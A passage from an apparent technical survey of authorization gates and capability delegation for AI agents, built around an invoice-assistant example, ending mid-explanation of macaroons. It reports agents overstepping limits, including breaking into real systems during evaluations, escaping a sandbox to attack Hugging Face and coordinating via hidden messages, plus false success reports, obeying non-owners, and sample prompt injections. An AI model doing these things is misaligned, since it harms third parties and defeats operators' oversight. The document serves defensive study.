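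An agent can propose an unauthorized call because of a prompt injection, an honest error, or the model pursuing its task beyond the scope the user set. Suppose the invoice assistant proposes paying a listed supplier 48,000 euros. The supplier's mail might contain a hidden instruction to pay a year in advance. The model might have misread an invoice for 4,800.00 euros. Or the clerk might have asked the assistant to settle everything before an audit, and the model proposed one large payment because that was quicker than asking the head of accounts.

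The gate's decision doesn't depend on which of these happened. It checks whether $\mathrm{Req}(c) \subseteq P$, and neither side of that condition contains the reason for the call. A payment of 48,000 euros is above the limit of 5,000, so the gate refuses it. Mellafe Zuvic applies the same argument to a model with a backdoor, which somebody has trained to behave badly when its input contains a particular phrase. Finding such backdoors in a model's weights is an unsolved research problem, but a gate can refuse the resulting call without doing so.

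Because the gate ignores the model's reason for a call, it can allow a payment that should not be made. If the supplier bills 4,800 euros for goods that never arrived, the payment is within the policy, so the gate allows it whether the model was deceived, mistaken or overeager.

The errors that agents make without any attacker are easy to underestimate. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted shell access, and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks in February 2026. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. One agent's owner told it to check its email and respond when appropriate. It answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had specified when to stop.

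Another agent obeyed a researcher who was not its owner. She asked it to delete an email containing a secret, but it had no tool for deleting email. After she pressed it and approved a drastic alternative, it disabled its owner's email setup on its own machine. It then reported success, although the secret was still accessible. In several other cases, agents also reported finishing tasks they had not finished. An operator who relies on an agent's account of its actions would miss these failures.

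Shapira and colleagues meant the study to find out which failures can occur, not how often they do. They had removed the usual restrictions on tools and ignored the software's advice against letting untrusted people talk to the agents.

### How often models propose unauthorized calls

Mellafe Zuvic reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized call after reading an injected instruction. The mean rate was 0.603 for twelve cheaper models, the kind a company might choose for large volumes of routine work, and 0.189 for fifteen flagship models. Rates varied widely within each group. Two cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air, attempted the call every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a flagship, never did.

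These are attempts in a sandbox, not successful attacks on real systems. One independent author reported them and gave no confidence intervals for the two means. The author also chose the grouping by price, which doesn't establish which models companies use.

Separate comparisons in the same paper show how much the wording of an attack matters. A crude injection is a bare request for the forbidden action, while a "task-aligned" one presents the action as a necessary step in the user's task. Gemma 3 12B never attempted the call after a crude injection, but did so in 57% of cases after a task-aligned one. For Mistral Large, the rate rose from about 3% to 46%. An operator who tests an agent only with crude attacks could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

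More expensive models are not always more resistant to attacks. Qin and colleagues ran 91 attacks against two of Anthropic's models without any guard, and the attacks succeeded 36.3% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 20.9% against the smaller Haiku 4.5. Perhaps a more skilled model completes more of the steps that an attack requires. Qin and colleagues also put their policy in a GPT model's prompt without enforcing it in code, but this helped only modestly.

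The best current models are much better at resisting prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for a test that allowed the attacker up to 15 attempts. Attacks succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer public tracker by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measured a 2.3% success rate within 15 attacks for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for another open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

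Such figures depend heavily on the test. In the results that Schneier quotes, Sol was the most resistant of the three versions of GPT-5.6, followed by Terra and then Luna, at 43.9%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the opposite order in OpenAI's own test of attacks hidden in outside content, where attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna. The setting also matters. VentureBeat reports that attackers succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment before Anthropic added safeguards, while the figure for a browser agent was about 31%.

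Rates like these don't show which defenses were missing when attacks succeeded against real products. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven such attacks, on products including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code, and maps each one to the security principles it violated:

| Principle | Attacks that violated it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow: sensitive data must not reach untrusted places | 11 |
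| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 3 |
| Protection of the enforcing components from tampering | 2 |
| Allowance for human mistakes, such as approving a prompt without understanding it | 2 |

The paper identifies a seventh violation of least privilege in its discussion of an attack on ChatGPT's memory feature. A malicious document or website planted instructions in the app's stored memories, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to an outside server. The app could contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it.

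These attacks were chosen as representative, so the counts don't estimate how common each failure is. Still, all eleven involved data going somewhere it shouldn't. A gate that checks each call separately will miss some attacks of this kind, as it would with the prices copied into a bank transfer.

### What two laboratories thought their agents could reach

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed two incidents that began without an outside attacker. In both, the agents had more authority than their operators believed.

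Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the model that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environments. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached the internet and broken into real systems, affecting three organizations.

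The operators thought the base authority $B$ covered only a few simulated machines, but the agents could reach the whole internet. The sentence in the prompt did not restrict that access, and Anthropic thinks it contributed to the models mistaking real companies for part of the exercise. A default-deny rule that allowed network connections only to the simulated machines would have blocked connections to those companies, whatever the model believed about them.

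The models also differed in how they handled signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 noted this in its written reasoning in all four runs but continued. Mythos 5 noted early on that its action would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real, though it had already broken into one company's application. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

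OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that started with much less access. In cybersecurity tests, they were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could install software packages through one internal service, which had its own internet connection for downloading them. The agents found ways to make the service send other requests for them and used it to leave messages for one another. In July 2026, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for solutions to their test problems.

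In Miller's terms, the agents had permission to use a package service and, through it, the authority to reach the internet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this as a failure of complete mediation, since the restrictions on direct connections did not cover requests that the service made for the agents. Default-deny can therefore leave agents with broad access even when the list of permitted tools is short, as it was here, because one tool on the list let them reach almost anywhere.

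The messages also show what can happen when agents judge their own authority. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognized in its reasoning that this was outside the task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued, although the second agent had no authority to give. Other agents refused to take part, so the models' training had some effect, but one agent's refusal didn't stop another from going ahead.

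The difficulty of the tests probably made this worse. The tests had 898 problems, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed in their messages during the incident were among these 198. OpenAI has since begun to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

### The case for training instead

One objection is that better training will make gates less necessary, and the evidence for this has become much stronger. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. VentureBeat reported an attack success rate of about 31% for Opus 5's predecessor before safeguards.

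Training can also avoid some drawbacks of cruder defenses. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a training method from researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH that teaches a model to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and a small model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. By comparison, an agent behind PromptGuard, a filter that discards suspicious documents, completed only 16% of its users' tasks under one kind of attack, because the filter also discarded data the agent needed.

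A well-trained model can also catch problems that a gate can't. It might notice that the goods on a 4,800-euro invoice never arrived, or that a supplier's message is oddly worded. It would propose fewer forbidden calls, so the gate would interrupt the clerk less often.

Training doesn't provide a fixed limit, however. When attackers could rewrite their injections around 250 times, they still succeeded against PIPETTE's models in up to 10% of the 40 hardest cases. PIPETTE also reports that more training data can produce a weaker defense. One copy of a small model was trained on 7,132 successful attacks and another on 4,282 from a different attack tool. New attacks then hijacked the first copy in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks and the second in up to 11. PIPETTE attributes this to the larger collection containing many rewordings of the same few tricks. The sample is small, but the pattern appeared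 in three of the four setups.

If an operator removes an entry from a default-deny policy, a correctly working gate still refuses everything it refused before. A retrained model, however, may allow calls that it used to refuse.

Even a rate of 2% matters when an attacker has many targets. Suppose 50 companies use the same invoice assistant, and an attacker has a 2% chance of hijacking each one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success is

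$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

The damage a hijacked assistant can do depends on what actions it can take. If the chance of an attack succeeding falls tenfold, but the operator responds by raising the payment limit from 5,000 to 50,000 euros, the expected loss from a single fraudulent payment at the limit stays the same.

Schneier thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. OpenAI's evidence on the Hugging Face incident also supports measures other than a gate. In a test it built afterwards, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by more than a factor of 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. That improvement came from changing the model's surroundings, and the agents in the incident had been running without that harness and prompt.

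Operators also change models, sometimes to save money. An operator who replaces Opus 5 with a cheap open model may lose most of the resistance from Anthropic's training, but the gate will still block the payment of 48,000 euros.

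## How does a default-deny gate decide a single tool call?

An operator can restrict an agent's tools in the harness, which determines which tools are described to the model, and later at the gate, which decides whether a call may run with its particular arguments. Hiding a tool works well if the agent never needs it. But the invoice assistant needs `pay_invoice`, and hiding its other tools doesn't distinguish a payment to a supplier from a payment to a thief.

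Mellafe Zuvic calls the first control "capability gating" and the second "per-call authorization". "Capability" here does not have its older meaning of an unforgeable reference. The two controls are easy to confuse because both can involve a list of allowed tools.

### What three frameworks check by default

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three products for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are general-purpose libraries, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic looked for code that checks the values of a call's arguments before the call takes effect, and refuses the call if the check fails. All three products let a developer choose which tools the agent has, but none checks argument values by default.

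LangChain looks up the name of the proposed tool, usually checks that the arguments have the right types, and runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but their return values don't reliably stop it. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. Both support human approval of a call, but developers have to build that step in themselves. Stripe's toolkit has a fixed list of actions and relies on a key that gives access to only some of Stripe's functions. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

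To demonstrate the problem, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fake merchant account and a fixed model output containing a tool call to redirect the merchant's income to an attacker. LangChain made the change. With a gate in front of the tool, the same call failed.

The audit covers specific versions of public code, not the server that Stripe hosts. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability, since developers using these products are responsible for authorization. This is reasonable, because the people who write a library can't know which accounts a company pays. But a developer who assumes the library handles authorization will build an agent without any authorization checks.

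### ScopeGate, step by step

The gate in that demonstration was ScopeGate, which Mellafe Zuvic wrote as a reference design. It contains no language model. It reads the proposed call, some trusted information about the session and a policy that the operator wrote beforehand, and it goes through these checks in order:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Each argument that the policy restricts must have one of the permitted values.
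3. If the tool moves money, the amount must be a finite number between zero and the limit.
4. If the policy requires protection against repeats, the session must supply an idempotency key. This is a unique label for one intended payment, so that a payment service that receives the same label twice pays only once.

ScopeGate allows the call only if it passes every check. The gate also refuses the call if its own code hits an error.

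Suppose the policy for `pay_invoice` lists the accounts of approved suppliers, sets a limit of 5,000 euros and requires a key. The model proposes three payments:

| Check | 4,200 euros, listed account | 4,200 euros, unlisted account | "NaN" euros, listed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | pass | pass | pass |
| Account | pass | **refuse** | pass |
| Amount | pass | not reached | **refuse** |
| Key | pass | not reached | not reached |

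The first payment runs. The second might come from a forged invoice, and the gate refuses it without having to recognize the forgery.

ScopeGate denies tools by default, but not arguments. The second check covers only the arguments that the policy mentions, so the model can put anything into any other argument, such as the reference line of a bank transfer.

### The amount that was not a number

The amount in the third payment is NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for the result of calculations such as zero divided by zero. Any size comparison between NaN and a number is false, so NaN is neither greater than 5,000 nor less than or equal to it.

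An early version of ScopeGate let NaN through. A natural way to write a limit is to refuse the payment if

$$a > 5000,$$

where $a$ is the amount. With NaN this condition is false, so the gate doesn't refuse. The corrected version allows the payment only if $a$ is finite and

$$0 \le a \le 5000.$$

This condition is also false for NaN, but now the gate refuses the call.

Refusing on every error would not have fixed the bug, because comparing NaN with a number doesn't cause an error. The first condition blocks certain amounts and allows all others, so it is a small denylist inside a gate that otherwise denies by default. For the gate to fail closed, each comparison in it must check for something that has to be true before the call can run.

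### What the tests of the gate can show

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 prepared calls that it should refuse. Some had invisible characters or look-alike letters in their arguments, and others had misspelled tool names, values of the wrong type, strange amounts or missing keys. These tests exposed the NaN bug, and after the fix the gate refused all 48. In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 attacked the gate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. The gate refused all 29 of its unauthorized calls. Of the other 11 attempts, nine were malformed and two were legitimate calls, which the gate allowed.

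Both tests mainly check for programming errors. An account number is either on the list or not, so an attacker's clever argument can't help unless the code has a bug. The same person wrote the gate and the 48 calls, and 40 rounds is a short attack. Mellafe Zuvic presents the results as limited to these tests, not as proof that nobody can bypass the gate.

The evidence that ScopeGate doesn't block legitimate work is weaker. ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls in one test, but a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of such calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time.

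*Before the Tool Call* reports a larger test, a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. Under a permissive policy, they succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts. Under the strictest policy, all 879 attempts failed, and nobody won the $5,000 prize. However, the paper says the strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a $0 limit. A gate with that policy only has to refuse everything, so the result shows that persuading the model didn't weaken the gate, but not that the gate could tell good transfers from bad ones. The paper's author also founded the company that runs the contest and develops the gate.

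### When several rules apply

A real policy has many rules, and two of them may disagree about the same call. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has two kinds of rules, `permit` and `forbid`. A gate that uses Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. If each rule stands for the set of requests it matches, the allowed requests are

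$$\bigcup_i \mathrm{Permit}_i \;\setminus\; \bigcup_j \mathrm{Forbid}_j.$$

An empty policy therefore allows nothing, and no number of `permit` rules can override a `forbid` rule. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe `forbid` rules as guardrails. The head of accounts could write:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-assistant",
  action == Action::"pay_invoice",
  resource in Group::"approved-suppliers"
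) when { context.amount > 0 && context.amount <= 5000 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"pay_invoice",
  resource
) when { resource.suspended };
```

The second rule stops payments to suspended suppliers, even if somebody later adds a broader `permit` rule. The order of the rules doesn't matter, unlike in Multics, which applied the first matching entry.

The second rule fails if the record of a new supplier has no field named `suspended`. Cedar can't evaluate the condition, and it ignores any rule that causes such an error. Ignoring a `permit` rule can only lead to more refusals, but ignoring a `forbid` rule can let a payment through. Cedar's validator catches this kind of mistake before the policy goes into use, provided that the operator describes the data correctly and the requests match that description. The head of accounts could also put the condition in the `permit` rule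 and require a field named `active`. If that field is missing, Cedar ignores the `permit` rule, and the gate refuses the payment.

Cedar's developers proved several of these properties in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes proofs that `forbid` overrides `permit`, that a request is denied if no `permit` rule matches, and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. The proofs apply to a short model of Cedar. Companies run a separate program written in Rust, and the developers compare the two on millions of random inputs. Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs, and random testing uncovered 21 more.

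Tether also lets refusals override permissions, and Sistla and colleagues checked its rules in Lean too. They proved that adding permissive rules to a policy can't undo a refusal. They also proved that if one policy requires another, no rule or default in the first can bypass the second. But these proofs also hold for a policy that ends in "default allow", so unlike Cedar's, they don't guarantee default-deny.

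Because Cedar is a restricted language, software can also compare two policies over every possible request, whereas ordinary tests cover only the requests someone chose to try. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to check whether one policy permits only requests that another also permits. When someone edits a policy, an operator could use the same check for no-amplification, to confirm that the new version permits nothing the original didn't.

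### When several gates judge the same call

A company may have one gate for permissions, another for budgets and a third that checks whether the data behind a call is reliable. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) combines their verdicts by applying the strictest one. From least to most strict, the possible verdicts are to run the call as proposed, correct or reduce it, refer it to a person, or block it.

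Some designs add up scores instead, which can cancel a refusal. Suppose three gates each give one point for approval and none for refusal, and a call runs if it gets two points. The permissions gate can refuse a payment and lose to the other two. In general, if gate $i$ has weight $w_i$ and a call needs a total of $\tau$, the others can outvote some gate exactly when

$$\tau \le \max_j \sum_{i \ne j} w_i.$$

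A gate that alters a call can invalidate an earlier gate's approval. Suppose the assistant proposes a payment of 4,800 euros, and the permissions gate approves it. The data gate then corrects the payment to 5,300 euros because the price was out of date. The approval was for a different payment, so Besanson's procedure runs every gate again on the corrected call. If two gates can alter calls, their order can also affect the result. In a check of 243 combinations of quantities, prices and budgets, swapping two such gates changed the result in 86.

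### Asking a person, and what to do without an answer

A gate can also refer a call to a person. In *Before the Tool Call*, the gate does this only after the call has passed all the other rules, so a person can't approve something the policy forbids. The paper specifies this third verdict, but its reference software didn't yet implement it.

If the policy refuses every unlisted account, it blocks first-time payments to new suppliers, and the head of accounts never sees the request. To make these payments possible, the policy has to allow them on condition that a person approves. That person has to check the account number independently, because a forged invoice also looks like a first-time payment. People may also approve too many requests without reading them.

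AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends human approval for calls that change data, send email or move money. The agent's work pauses until someone responds or a time limit expires. AWS also advises planning for the case where nobody responds, so that a legitimate payment isn't dropped without anyone noticing. Under default-deny, the system can ask a second person or tell the clerk about the delay, but it must not treat a missing response as approval.

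The same applies if the gate itself doesn't answer. *Before the Tool Call* requires the harness to refuse every call while the authorization service is unavailable. Operators can switch this off during development, but the log records that they did. In the banking contest, the gate also refused 173 requests it couldn't evaluate, for example because a required field was missing. Failing closed means an outage stops all the assistant's work. Someone who overloads the gate can delay the company's payments, but can't use the outage to get an unauthorized one through.

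### Where the gate should run

The code that makes the decision can run inside the agent's own program, in a separate program on the same machine, or on another machine. Mellafe Zuvic, who tested only the first arrangement, argues that all three are equally secure if every call with side effects passes through the gate and the model can't influence the policy.

Those conditions are harder to meet when the gate runs on the agent's own machine. An agent that can run commands there might edit the policy or stop the gate, and *aiAuthZ* argues that a compromised program also compromises any permission system inside it. The invoice assistant has only four tools, none of which can change a program, so a gate on the same machine may be enough unless someone gives the assistant a shell.

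An agent can still bypass an external gate. *aiAuthZ* describes tests with two agent products whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still active alongside the gate. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gate. The paper suggests checking the agent's configuration for such tools, or putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gate. Its strongest remedy is to keep all passwords and keys on the gate's machine and have the gate add them to a call only after allowing it. A payment tool that bypasses the gate then lacks the key it needs to make a payment.

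A gate on another machine can also verify who is asking. In *aiAuthZ*, each user signs their messages with a secret key, and the gate applies the permissions of whoever signed the latest one. An email that claims to come from the head of accounts therefore gives the clerk's session no additional rights. In a comparison on nine cases of agent failure, this design stopped all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments stopped four and missed the five in which someone pretended to be the agent's owner. Signatures don't help if an injected instruction asks for something the clerk is allowed to do.

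The paper doesn't compare its gate with an equally strict one inside the agent's program, so the case for a separate machine depends on the argument about compromised programs, not on a measured difference in security.

### Allowlists and blocklists

A gate with an allowlist refuses anything that isn't on the list, while a gate with a blocklist allows it. The 48 test calls illustrate an advantage of the allowlist. If an attacker adds an invisible character to an account number, the altered number doesn't match any entry on either list. The gate refuses the payment if it uses an allowlist. If it uses a blocklist, it lets the payment through, and the bank's software might then remove the character and pay the attacker.

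An allowlist also stops legitimate calls that nobody anticipated. *aiAuthZ* measured this on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection. Its gate, which allowed payments only to known recipients, blocked all seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but also one legitimate payment to a new recipient. Without any attack, the share of completed tasks fell from 100% to 80% for both models. Since a single blocked payment caused this drop, there were probably only about five tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a real company would have the problem. No attack succeeded against either model in the runs without a defense, so on this test the gate lowered task completion with no measured reduction in successful attacks.

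For payments, an allowlist is still the better choice. The company knows most of its suppliers in advance, a person can review a refused payment, and money sent to a thief may never come back. An agent that does open-ended research on the web is a harder case, because nobody can list all the pages it might need. An operator might let it read almost any page but keep a strict allowlist for everything it can send or change.

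Cedar combines an allowlist with a denylist. Its `permit` rules form the allowlist, and its `forbid` rules deny specific exceptions to it. A mistake in a `forbid` rule can let through only what some `permit` rule already allows.

### What a gate can enforce in principle

A gate that refuses every action is secure but useless, so Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which policies a gate can enforce without interfering with an agent that complies. Here, a policy is a set of acceptable sequences of actions. The gate bases its decision on the actions that have already run and the next one the agent proposes. It must decide before that action runs, because the action can't be undone afterwards.

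Ray proves that such a gate exists exactly when the policy meets two conditions. First, the policy must be a safety property, meaning that every violation becomes visible after a finite number of actions. Second, the gate must be able to compute, from the actions so far and the proposed one, whether a violation has occurred. A daily limit for each supplier meets both conditions if the gate remembers the day's payments. A rule that the agent may send nothing after the user withdraws access also meets both.

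A rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed fails the first condition. No finite sequence of actions violates it, because a missing confirmation might still arrive. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't know whether a confirmation will follow, so allowing the payment risks leaving it unconfirmed forever, and refusing it risks blocking an agent that would have complied. The operator can avoid this by changing the rule to require confirmation before the payment, or to refuse a second payment until someone has confirmed the first.

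The second condition excludes policies that depend on a judgment the gate can't make exactly. The gate can check whether an email's recipient is on a list, but to detect personal data in the text, it needs a classifier or another language model, which will make mistakes. To keep the share of forbidden calls it allows below a chosen limit, the gate must block at least a certain share of legitimate calls. That minimum depends on the information the gate uses, so better information can lower it, but combining classifiers that use the same information can't.

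In one experiment, Ray used 23 models to judge 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attacks. When the method had to guarantee that at most 5% of attacks got through, it blocked every instruction for every model. This was due more to the small sample than to the models. The method set its threshold using only half of the attacks, which was too few to guarantee 5% even for a perfect judge. A more robust finding is that judges are easy to mislead. Adding a short text that claimed an administrator's approval raised the share of attacks missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. A gate that only compares the account number with a list would ignore such a text.

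Ray also shows that if a policy language's rules can use two counters that go up and down, no algorithm can decide for every policy whether that policy will ever refuse anything. The proof, much like the one by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, is a reduction from a simple model of a computer. The question is decidable for a more limited language that still covers spending limits, quotas and withdrawn access.

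These enforcement results cover what the gate lets through, not how the agent reacts to a refusal. In another experiment, Ray ran an agent with and without a gate that relied on a small language model. Over 949 runs in each condition, the gate reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it intervened in 78% of calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. Ray takes these five as evidence that refusals changed what the agent did next.

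This limits what an operator can learn from a trial run. AWS recommends first running a gate in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them. From the log, an operator can see that the gate would have refused a payment to an unlisted account, but not what the assistant would have tried next.

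## How is authority kept from growing when agents delegate?

In July 2026, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory. One of its helper agents instead ran a recursive delete that destroyed most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the damage to an agent that had access to the whole file system, which the user's request had not authorized. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the case to show that an agent can delegate a task without passing on the task's limits.

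Authority can also grow because the agent that receives a task has rights of its own. Suppose the company runs a reporting agent that can read every department's files. A clerk who may see only invoices tells the invoice assistant to ask the reporting agent for the payroll totals. If the reporting agent uses its own rights, the clerk gets figures from a file they couldn't have opened. The Tymshare compiler failed in the same way. A default-deny gate doesn't block the read, because the policy explicitly permits the reporting agent to read the payroll file.

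### A chain of any length

The rule against both failures is that a helper's grant must lie within the grant of the agent that started it. Let $G_0$ be the grant the user gave to the first agent, and $G_k$ the authority of the agent that is $k$ handoffs away. At every handoff the rule requires

$$G_{k+1} \subseteq G_k.$$

It follows by induction that $G_n \subseteq G_0$ for every $n$. The case $n = 0$ holds because every set is a subset of itself. Now suppose $G_k \subseteq G_0$ for some $k$. By the rule, every effect in $G_{k+1}$ is also in $G_k$, and so it is in $G_0$. The claim therefore holds for a chain of any length.

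The harness only has to compare each helper's authority with its parent's. If an agent starts several helpers, each has its own chain back to the user, so the bound holds for every agent in the tree. It also holds for all of them together, because a union of subsets of $G_0$ is a subset of $G_0$.

The invoice assistant's helper for extracting amounts can only call `read_file` on the invoices folder, so neither it nor any agent it starts can pay anyone or send mail.

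The induction requires $G_k$ to be everything the agent can do, not only what its parent gave it. The reporting agent breaks this condition because it received a narrow request but already had the right to read the payroll file. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proves a similar bound for third-party agent add-ons, which also holds only in an environment where code has no other way to get authority.

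The harness also has to decide whether one grant lies within another. It can't check every call, because a grant can cover infinitely many. If grants could be arbitrary programs, no method could compare them in every case. Practical systems therefore restrict grants to forms that are easy to compare, such as folders and lists of commands.

### CapScope's three rules

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system of this kind for coding agents. It runs on Pi, an open-source toolkit for building these agents. A capability in CapScope is a pair $\mathrm{Cap}[e, \varphi]$, where $e$ is a type of effect (reading, writing or running a command) and $\varphi$ is a test on the arguments. For example, $\varphi$ might accept only paths inside the folder `src/`.

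The harness keeps a separate store of capabilities for each agent, outside the text that the model reads, and nothing the model reads or writes can change that store. The model names files in ordinary text, so it doesn't hold capabilities the way Dennis and Van Horn's programs did.

Three rules govern the stores:

- **Mint** creates authority. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, and it proposes the permissions that the task will need. Ordinary code checks the proposal and freezes it as a ceiling $D$ for the whole task.
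- **Derive** gives authority to a helper. The model asks for a set of capabilities $C'$, and the harness installs only those that fit under the ceiling.
- **Invoke** runs a tool call if some capability in the calling agent's own store has the right type of effect and its test accepts the arguments. Otherwise the harness refuses the call.

Write $c' \preceq c$ if two capabilities have the same type of effect and every argument that $c'$ accepts is one that $c$ accepts too. A helper started by the first agent then gets the store

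$$\Sigma_{\text{helper}} = \{\, c' \in C' \mid \text{there is a } c \in D \text{ with } c' \preceq c \,\}.$$

If that helper delegates in turn, its own store replaces $D$. Only Mint creates authority and Derive only narrows it, so the induction applies with the ceiling as $G_0$.

The first agent, which coordinates the others, may have a narrower store than the ceiling. For example, it may be unable to write any files itself but able to start a helper that can. In Miller's terms, it has no permission to write but has the authority to do so through the helper. The induction must therefore start from the ceiling rather than from the coordinator's own store.

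### The test runner that cannot edit source

Bouras and colleagues illustrate the rules with a developer who asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a login module. The ceiling lets agents read the project, write inside `src/` and run two checking tools, `pytest` and `mypy`. The coordinator starts a runner, which may read the tests and run `pytest`, and later starts a patcher, which may edit the source.

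An attacker has planted a file among the tests. When the runner runs the tests, the output includes an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and the new one must go into `src/auth/keys.py`. The attacker chose this key and could use it to forge login tokens. The runner takes the notice as genuine and proposes the edit, but the harness refuses because the runner's store contains no capability for writing.

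A list of forbidden actions would have allowed this write, because the file is an ordinary source file. A default-deny policy shared by every agent in the task would also have allowed it, because the repair requires writing to `src/`. CapScope can allow the patcher to write there without also allowing the runner, the agent that reads the poisoned output.

The invoice helper has the same protection. If a supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay another account, the helper may propose the payment, but the gate will deny the call because the helper's grant doesn't include `pay_invoice`.

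### What happened in 300 runs

Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They put an injected instruction in one of five places: the README, an instruction file named AGENTS.md that the harness loads automatically, a skill file (a reusable set of instructions), a comment in the source code, or the output of the tests. The instruction asked the agent to run a script in the project or write to a project file, which would have been normal in some other task. With three trials of each combination, there were 75 runs under each of four kinds of authorization:

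| Authorization | Runs where the injected effect occurred | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison. Both policies were specific to the task and fixed before any agent read the injected text, and agents completed the same number of repairs under each. The main difference is that CapScope gives each agent its own share of the authority. CapScope didn't make the model better at resisting the injected text, since the model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs.

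All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues attribute them to two kinds of overly wide grant. A helper might get permission to write to a whole directory when it needed only one file, or the injected text might affect how the coordinator described a helper's task, so that the coordinator, or the code that fills in permissions it omitted, chose the capability the attacker wanted. In either case the action was under the ceiling and the helper had a capability for it, so no authority had grown. No-amplification limits what a helper can be granted, but a model that has read the attacker's text may still choose the grant within that limit.

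Only two of the seven failed repairs were due to a ceiling that was too narrow. In two others, the runner proposed the correct fix, which it was not authorized to make, but the proposal never reached the patcher. The other three produced working code but exceeded the 15-minute limit. Refusals explain part of the extra time, because agents often tried again. In 27 of the 34 runs where the model proposed the attack, it did so repeatedly.

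The experiment tested one model, qwen3.5-flash, on small repairs, and its helpers did not start helpers of their own. CapScope also doesn't keep files secret. A runner limited to reading the tests can still search the rest of the project with `grep`, because the command tool permits such read-only programs everywhere.

### Building a macaroon

CapScope's stores work because one harness starts every helper and checks every call. If the helper runs on another company's computer, the server that holds the invoices needs another way to check what the helper may read. The assistant could request a narrower token from a central server at each handoff, but no agent could delegate while the central server is down.

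Macaroons avoid this by letting whoever holds a token narrow it on their own. *Macaroons*, a 2014 paper by Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, introduced them. They use HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code for any message, but someone who sees only the message and its code can't work out the key.

Suppose the file server has a secret key $K$.

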